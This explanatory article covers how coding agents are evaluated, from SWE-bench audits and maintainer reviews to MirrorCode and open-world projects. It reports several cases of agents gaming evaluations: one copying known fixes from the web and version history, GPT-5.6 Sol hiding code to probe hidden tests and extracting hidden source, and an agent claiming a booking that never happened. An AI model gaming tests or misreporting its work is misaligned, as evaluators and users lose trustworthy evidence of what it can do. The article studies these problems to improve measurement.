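# Open-world evaluation of coding agents, pass/fail benchmarks, and the counting of human interventions

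## What pass/fail scores, open-world evaluations and autonomy mean

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to plan, write and run code over many steps to finish a task a person has set. It opens and edits the files itself, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again, whereas a chatbot prints a snippet for the user to paste.

Most evidence about how good coding agents are comes from pass/fail benchmarks and open-world evaluations. A pass/fail benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a program scores each one as solved or not. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few long, realistic projects, such as building a compiler or publishing an app, and people then closely examine what it did and made. Someone may step in to help the agent during a project, and evaluators have no agreed way to decide how much help it can get before the result no longer counts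 as autonomous.

### The agent is a model plus a scaffold

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model the task, and the model returns a request, such as to run a command. The scaffold then runs the command and sends back the output. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out. The log is the record of all these messages, actions and outputs.

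An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out. This is one reason why NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, leaves agents out of its best-practice document on automated evaluation. Much of the document's advice also applies to agents, but they raise additional problems with reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which a test usually runs.

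Anthropic also distinguishes an agent's log from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its log with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a grader that checks the outcome looks in the database.

### What a passing test establishes

For code, the usual way to check the outcome is a unit test: a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose the task is to write a function, `total`, that adds up a shopping basket and applies a discount. A test for it could be three lines of Python:

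```python
def test_half_price():
    basket = [10, 20]
    assert total(basket, discount=0.5) == 15
```

The first line names the test, the second sets up a basket with two prices, and the third calls the agent's function and fails the test unless it returns 15. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, works the same way on a larger scale. It gives the agent reported problems from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before.

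Graders of this kind are fast, cheap to run and repeatable, but narrow. A function that returns 15 whatever the basket holds would pass the test above. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent meets the scoring rule without doing the task the rule stands for. These graders can just as easily fail correct code, for example if the instructions never mention the name `total` and the agent sensibly writes `basket_total`.

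A measure has construct validity if it tracks the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a person's height, which can be read off a tape measure, with "mathematical reasoning", which researchers have to infer from scores. They gain some confidence in that inference if different tests of the ability agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less well with tests of other things (discriminant validity).

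*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In a coding benchmark, the phenomenon might be skill at maintaining software, the task might be to fix reported bugs in popular Python projects, and the metric might be whether the tests pass. This benchmark could mismeasure that skill if popular Python projects do not represent the software people maintain, or if code can pass the tests without properly fixing the bug.

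Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The articles run only to 2024 and few of them cover code generation, so these figures describe general practice in the field, not whether any particular coding benchmark is sound.

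Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a coding benchmark score can be too high or too low. It can be too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and developers' training increasingly resembles the benchmarks. It can be too low because an automatic grader records a failure even when the agent ran into an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website uses to keep out automated visitors), a limit on the number of requests, or a crashed server. The two errors don't cancel predictably, so a single percentage is hard to correct afterwards.

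### Five levels of evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues offer open-world evaluation as a complement to benchmarks and place it at the end of a gradient with five levels. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the essay version of the same work, attach examples to the levels:

1. Single-turn questions. The model answers one question, often multiple-choice, and a program compares the answer with a key. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, is an example.
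2. Open-ended chat. The model writes a free reply to a realistic request, as in WildBench, which collects difficult requests from real users.
3. Agent benchmarks that grade only the outcome. SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, checks whether the tests pass and ignores how the agent got there.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis. METR, a research organisation, rates agents by how long a task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Evaluators at this level also read the logs for errors and reward hacking.
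5. Open-world evaluations, such as the project in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents build a compiler for the programming language C.

As evaluators move down the list, they learn more about each attempt, but they spend more money and expert time on it and lose the ability to repeat the evaluation exactly. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade but the least like real use, since people rarely ask models multiple-choice questions in practice.

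A task's level can depend on how people administer it. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks from professional work, for human experts to grade, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation. Many published results come from GDPval-AA, a version that a language model grades and that is much more like a benchmark of the third kind.

### Five dimensions, none of them decisive

To say what counts as open-world, Kapoor and colleagues give five dimensions on which an evaluation can lean one way or the other.

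| Dimension | Typical of a benchmark | Typical of an open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, over many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task, or few enough to inspect closely |
| Human intervention | People set up the environment and then stay out | People may step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle |
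| Method of evaluation | One aggregate figure over many runs | Mainly close analysis of the logs |

Whether a project counts as an open-world evaluation depends on the overall pattern, not on any single dimension. Carlini's compiler project ran in a sandbox, which makes it resemble a benchmark on the first dimension, but it counts because it was one long task with human intervention and people judged it by examining the work. A real-world setting is not enough by itself. Anthropic used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, but the aim was to ship fixes. Kapoor and colleagues would treat such work as an evaluation only if someone documents the agent's part in it systematically and in public.

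The criteria are deliberately flexible, so two careful readers can classify the same project differently. This is clearest on the fourth dimension, which is whether people may intervene "beyond merely setting up the environment". Five of the ten open-world evaluations the paper surveys fall at the benchmark end of this dimension, because its table lists their human role as "setup-only". These five are a livestream in which Anthropic's Claude played a Pokémon game, the AI Village (several agents pursuing open-ended goals together), a web browser built by agents at the software company Cursor, a set of office tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and a design tool built with OpenAI's Codex.

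Part of this may be because evaluators could be free to help but never need to, and the table might record only what happened. And since no dimension is decisive, a project with no human help can qualify on the other four. This doesn't explain the table's entry for the Pokémon livestream. The paper's text cites human intervention as one reason the livestream counts as open-world, and the essay by Kapoor and colleagues places that intervention "during the evaluation", but the table lists people as doing only the setup. Whichever is right, a reader can't tell how much help an agent had just from knowing that a result came from an open-world evaluation.

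### Three questions inside one headline

Imagine the headline "AI agent builds payroll system." The agent made twenty attempts, and one produced working software. During that attempt, an engineer restarted a crashed server and later told the agent where to find a password it had already received. The headline is true, but it doesn't separate three questions: whether the agent can do the task at all (yes), how often it succeeds (once in twenty attempts), and how much human help it needed (two interventions).

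Evaluators who care about the first question use upper-bound elicitation, which means looking for the best an agent can do under favourable conditions rather than its average performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods, which are writing better prompts, giving the model tools, putting it in a scaffold, having several copies criticise each other, and generating many answers and keeping the best. On long projects, clearing incidental obstacles by hand serves the same purpose. For Kapoor and colleagues, the motive is early warning. What an agent can do today only with a large budget and a helpful engineer may soon be cheap and common, and institutions need time to prepare.

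UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats capability as a curve that depends on how much computation the agent may use on a task. If the curve is still rising when the evaluator stops the run, the score is a lower bound on the agent's ability. A hard cap on computation also cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most, so a failure on one of them may reflect the cap rather than the agent's ability.

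The phrase "upper bound" can mislead because it is used in two senses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all. A genuine success proves that the system can do at least that kind of task, though it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. Failures, however many, leave it partly open whether the system can do the task, because no principled method exists for telling whether the evaluators got the best out of it, and a new scaffold or further training might turn a failure into a success. The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is mostly about wording. They use "upper bound" to mean the best performance anyone has managed to produce, which in Barnett and Thiergart's terms is a lower bound on what the system could do.

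How often an agent succeeds is a question about repetition. Language models have chance built into them, and the same agent on the same task may succeed today and fail tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the term outcome consistency for the degree to which an agent gets the same result each time. Two standard measures pull the questions of possibility and reliability apart. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

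- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, is *p*^*k*.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in three attempts in a row is about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is about 98%. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt, like the payroll agent if its record is typical, has roughly a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. Someone who publishes only that success shows that the agent can do the task but leaves out how often it succeeds, which a customer would want to know.

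An average over many tasks can also mislead about reliability. One agent might solve half the tasks in a benchmark every time and the other half never. Another might solve each task half the time. Both score 50% on a first attempt. Over three attempts, the first agent still scores 50%, whether we count tasks solved at least once (pass@3) or all three times (pass^3), while the second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

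The remaining question is how much help the agent had. Benchmarks are designed so that nobody steps in once the run starts. Open-world evaluations allow people to step in, so evaluators have to record what those people did. A human intervention is anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent can do or does next. Restarting the crashed server was an intervention against an incidental obstacle, while reminding the agent of its password was an avoidable intervention, because the agent's own failing made it necessary. Kapoor and colleagues counted the two kinds separately when they had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store, though they concede that the agent's accomplishment can be hard to distinguish from the human contribution.

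Autonomy here means how far an agent gets on a stated task without human help, not how good the result is. An agent that works alone for a week can deliver a much worse program than one that needed a reminder. But human help can also affect the success rate. If the payroll agent succeeded in twelve of twenty attempts with an engineer on call and in one of twenty without, both rates would be correct, but readers would need to know whether an engineer was available to interpret either one.

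## Scores from automated tests, and what reviewers say of code that passes

Many benchmarks for coding agents copy the format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They built its tasks from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers review the changes and decide whether to merge them.

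Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks that wouldn't install or run, which left 2,294.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

1. The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the repository (the project's whole collection of code) from before the fix. The average repository has about 438,000 lines.
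2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. It never sees the tests that will grade the patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
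4. The task counts as resolved if every test in both sets passes.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no credit for partial progress. A patch that fixes most of a bug but fails one test scores the same as no valid patch (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, a score since surpassed. The model had to write its patch from a few files that a search tool had selected, whereas today's agents explore the repository and run the code themselves.

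Two later versions of SWE-bench matter more than the original. For SWE-bench Verified (2024), OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that had no major problems. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, and people added written requirements to each issue. Its public set has 731 tasks.

All three versions take their tests from the original pull requests. Developers wrote those tests to confirm that a particular fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate every other fix someone might submit. The tests can therefore be too weak, accepting wrong fixes, or too strict, rejecting correct ones.

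### Why a score can be too high

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. It asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The Python function that does this accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. Agents submitted 25 patches that leave out the conversion:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # the human fix
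env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # an agent's patch
```

Both lines do the same thing if the password is already text, and the original test uses only the password "secret". The agent's version would crash with a numeric password.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding gaps like this. A language model first writes tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never run. A model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass all the tests so far, and the system adds tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project of the same kind, found that 15.7% of passing patches were wrong, but that figure covers only the 26 Verified tasks whose tests it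 had found inadequate.

These corrections depend on the quality of the new tests. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the Django issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so one could object that the new test adds a requirement. They tried to prevent this by having a model look for new tests tied too closely to the human fix and loosen them. Still, the one in five may include some patches that a maintainer would have accepted.

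A model can also pass because it saw the answer in training, since the repositories are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task. All three could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini reproduced both from the task's ID alone.

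This shows that the models remember some tasks, but not how much their scores depend on this memory. To estimate how much, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues, changed names throughout the code (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what it does. Four models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

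To check whether scores fell on Verified because the disguised code was harder to work with, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to tasks that postdate the models' release, which the models are unlikely to have seen. The agents needed more steps, but their scores held up, so familiarity probably explains much of the drop on Verified. The four models include small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the largest models may depend on memory more or less than these do.

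An agent with internet access can look up a fix it hasn't memorized. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. A language model reviewed the log of each attempt and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the repository's own version history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

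If 63% of Opus's successes had depended on finding the fix, its score would have fallen by about 55 points, not 14. So the agent could apparently have solved most of the tasks where it found the fix without it, and looked it up because that was easier. Cursor sells coding agents and promotes its own benchmark, but others have found the same leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying fixes from the version history.

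Sealing the environment doesn't prevent training on similar tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues also blame for inflated scores. They note that leading platforms for running benchmarks, such as Harbor, are also used for training. A model could improve at compact, well-specified tasks with hidden tests without improving as much at the messier work that people want done.

### Why a score can be too low

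In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct code. It gave its o3 model 64 attempts at each Verified task and selected only the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each selected task, and another team checked any problem they flagged.

OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

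- 35.5% had tests that demand a particular implementation. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails at once.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The agent sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
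- 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks. Even if the 362 tasks outside that group were all sound, around 16% of Verified would be faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged all the original fixes. But a maintainer's approval of a fix is weak evidence that its tests would accept a different correct fix.

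Overly strict tests can also favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. An agent that worked only from the issue would probably have failed.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286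 and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The total may be an underestimate, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter got no closer review. Not all the faults lower scores, since the audit also counts tests that are too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents chose it for 4.1%.

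Neither audit shows how much a published score would change if the strict tests were fairer. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to measure this. They gave two language models the issue and the tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The pair of models flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks as too strict. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the fair ones. The fair ones were mostly easy for agents, though, so the error rate could be higher on hard tasks.

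Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. Counting these as successes would raise the scores of the top 30 submissions to Verified by up to 12 points. Some of these patches are probably still wrong, because looser tests also pass bad code. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that nobody had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed the loosened versions.

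Scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to how the tests are written. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail just because the evaluator ran them on a different operating system or version of Python. Limited budgets can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues argue that nobody can afford to run a project hundreds of times when each run costs thousands of dollars, so benchmarks are limited to tasks and budgets small enough to repeat. An agent that would succeed with more computation, or with someone to clear an incidental obstacle, scores zero.

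Even if these corrections roughly cancel out on average, the published scores could still rank the agents in the wrong order, because the corrections affect different patches and don't affect every agent equally. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the top submissions' scores by 14.56 points on average, while the looser tests raise scores by up to 12. Among the top five agents, Yu and colleagues' tests lowered one score by 12 points and another by 16.6.

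### What reviewers found in code that passed

Maintainers ask for more than working code, because other people will have to read, test and change it for years. METR has twice compared test results with the judgement of human reviewers.

In August 2025, METR gave 18 real issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

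METR's researchers then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 tasks and asked whether a maintainer could merge the code as it stood. None of it was ready, including the four patches that had passed the tests.

| Defect | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
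| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core function, the two columns look much the same. Four passing patches are too few for small differences to be meaningful, but there is no sign that passing code is better documented or tidier.

One of the stdlib-js tasks asked for a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it did the same thing as the human-written version. But it was longer, didn't use a helper function the library already had, and checked its inputs unnecessarily. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

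The study is small, and METR staff reviewed the code, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects are mature and have high standards, so the same code might be fine for a small company's internal tool. The scaffold was also basic, and METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents could do.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

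METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from, and mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that careful reviewers can disagree about the same code or that standards change. METR therefore treated 68% as full human performance, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

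Even on this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 points lower than the score from the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they found that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

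The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer could recognise a human patch from the project's history, or guess from the style that a model had written one. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR was lenient towards the agents in one respect: it asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common defect in its earlier study.

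METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's and Aggarwal and Hu's results, but METR's sample was small and not random. The standards also differed, because Aggarwal and Hu count a patch if it passes the loosened tests, whereas a maintainer might reject the same patch for its style. If METR's check missed many acceptable patches, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

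METR also calculated a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, under each standard. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes if the code only had to pass the tests and about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept it. Neither number is precise, because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length, but the difference is large. The study has much weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates are also rising more slowly than test scores, and that evidence mostly disappears if one looks only at models that were the best available when they came out.

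### Could the agents have fixed the rejected code?

Human developers rarely get everything right on the first attempt either. A maintainer asks for changes, and the developer makes them before the code is merged. In both studies, the agent submitted its code once and never saw the reviewer's comments. The studies therefore measured how often a first draft was ready to merge, not how often an agent could produce mergeable code with feedback.

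A round of feedback might well have helped. Many of the defects are easy to describe, such as missing documentation or an overlooked helper function. METR estimated in 2025 that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes across all the patches. METR thinks better instructions alone might solve many of the remaining problems.

On the other hand, all 15 patches in the 2025 study had at least three kinds of defect, so one comment would not have been enough. Instructions don't always work either, since three of the four passing patches had formatting or typing problems even though METR had told the agent to run the project's formatting checks where they existed. An agent may also break something while fixing something else. Where a maintainer found that the code didn't solve the problem, the agent would have needed a new solution.

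METR proposes a study comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch when both can revise their work. Reviewers' comments would count as human interventions, so a patch that a maintainer accepts after three rounds of review shows less autonomy than one accepted straight away, even if the final code is identical. The newest model in either completed study dates from 2025, and METR cautions that later ones might do better.

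### One model, three time horizons

People still have to decide what counts as a success when scoring is automatic. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on what it does with such runs:

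| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

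Evaluators can sometimes avoid this choice by closing the loophole and running the task again, as Cursor did when it cut off internet access. But they have to notice the loophole first, usually by reading the logs. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed runs depends partly on the evaluator.

### What benchmarks still do well

None of these critics wants to abandon benchmarks, which are cheap to rerun on each new model. METR's maintainer study needed four paid experts and covered 95 of Verified's 500 issues, so repeating it for every new model would be slow and expensive.

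Different groups can also check one another's results. The Center for AI Safety tested the SWE-bench Pro set-up it built for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for open-world evaluations, concede that these can't rank models cleanly, because with only a few runs, chance can make a bigger difference than the choice of agent.

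A benchmark ranks models more reliably when their scores are further apart. In the data that Yu and colleagues used, only 2.4 points separated the first agent on Verified from the fifth, while stronger tests changed individual scores by 12 points or more, so the order at the top means little. A much larger difference appears on SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The largest drop Cursor found on this benchmark when it sealed the environment was 20.7 points, and subtracting that from the later score still leaves a rise of over 36 points.

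The faults are also unusually easy to study because the tasks are fixed and the old patches are available. Aggarwal and Hu could regrade thousands of patches without running an agent again. Researchers can then repair the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a new version, for which experts audited every task and discarded those with faulty tests. A parallel project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, instead revised 102 tasks that earlier audits and public reports had identified.

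Even with better tests, SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro would still measure changes to existing programs. The average human fix changes about 33 lines in the original SWE-bench and about 107 in Pro. Benchmarks that require whole programs are a different task because the agent has to decide how to structure the software.

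## Benchmarks that ask for a complete application

A benchmark can ask an agent to build a whole program and still score the result with fixed tests, with no person involved while the agent works. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* scores the finished code automatically, just as SWE-bench scores a one-line fix. In one MirrorCode run, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention.

Tests are harder to write for a complete application. SWE-bench's tests call functions in a project that already exists. An agent that starts from an empty folder chooses the programming language, the files and the name of every function, so the test writer can't know in advance which functions to call. These benchmarks therefore usually use end-to-end tests, which run the finished program as a user would and check what it prints, displays or saves.

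### Grading a program without knowing its design

Suppose the task is to build a to-do list for the web, and the instructions say that users must be able to add a task. The agent builds one that works, but the button for adding a task says "Save". A test author who expected it to say "Add" might have written this script to operate the page:

```python
page.fill("input", "Buy milk")
page.click("text=Add")
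assert "Buy milk" in page.inner_text("ul")
```

The script's first line types a task into the text box, the second clicks the "Add" button, and the third checks that the task appears in the list. The script fails at the second line because the page labels that button "Save", though a person would have clicked it without hesitating.

The evaluator can prevent this by writing an interface contract, which specifies what the tests will rely on, such as labels, commands or file names. But a detailed contract also leaves the agent fewer design decisions. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to several earlier benchmarks, including NL2Repo-Bench, in which the instructions describe the structure of the code and the agent fills it in.

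Another solution is to replace the script with a browser agent, a language model that operates a web browser and follows instructions in plain English, such as "add a task called Buy milk". It would probably find the "Save" button. *ViBench*, a benchmark of web applications, uses an evaluator that adapts to whatever the coding agent has built. But a browser agent can pass a broken app. If the to-do list displays a new task but never stores it, the task disappears when the user reloads the page, and the agent will detect this only if its instructions include a reload.

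Each way of grading a whole application has typical errors in both directions:

| Method | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with that of a reference program | The two programs differ on an input that nobody tested | The output is just as good but has an extra space or rounds a number differently |
| Hidden end-to-end tests | The app gives the right answers but is far too slow to use | A test checks for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned |
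| Browser-driven checks | A new task appears on the page but is gone after a reload | The browser agent can't operate a date picker that a person could |
| Interface contract | The "Add" button exists but does nothing, and the test only looks for the button | The app works but saves its list under a different file name |
| Language model as judge | The code looks complete but crashes when someone runs it | The judge overlooks a feature because it is on another screen |

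Most benchmarks combine several of these methods. They usually hide at least some of the tests, because an agent that can see every test could write the expected answers into its code.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and announced in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), covers 25 existing programs that people operate by typing commands. They range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. An attempt works as follows:

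1. The agent receives the original program, which it can run but can't read, along with documentation and examples of test inputs. It has no internet access.
2. It writes its own version in a programming language that the evaluators choose. It can check this version against the visible tests as often as it likes.
3. The evaluators copy the agent's code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't secretly pass its work on to the old one.
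4. A script compares the two programs' output on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent has never seen 34% of them. The task counts as solved only if the output matches exactly on every test.

As a check on these defences, Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

This design avoids much of SWE-bench's trouble with overly strict tests. To find out how the program should handle an empty file, the agent can run the original on one. Yang and colleagues rely on the same idea in ProgramBench, which has 200 programs. They audited every task and found no tests that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation.

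The best-known MirrorCode result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, and that the most complex programs in the benchmark would take months. The wide range shows how rough such estimates are. Epoch AI describes the gotree task as solved, although the result is a failure under MirrorCode's own rule. According to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for editing dates.

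The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks at launch, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. It also reports that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. That doesn't necessarily make the solve rate too harsh. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and the share of tests passed needn't match the share of the program that works, since some features have many more tests than others.

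No model solved any of the largest programs at launch. The 19-day run, which cost $2,600, was on one of the largest tasks, so it probably ended without a complete solution. If so, an agent can work for weeks without help and still not finish the program. Epoch AI's current leaderboard stops each attempt after seven days and leaves out the small programs, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the launch.

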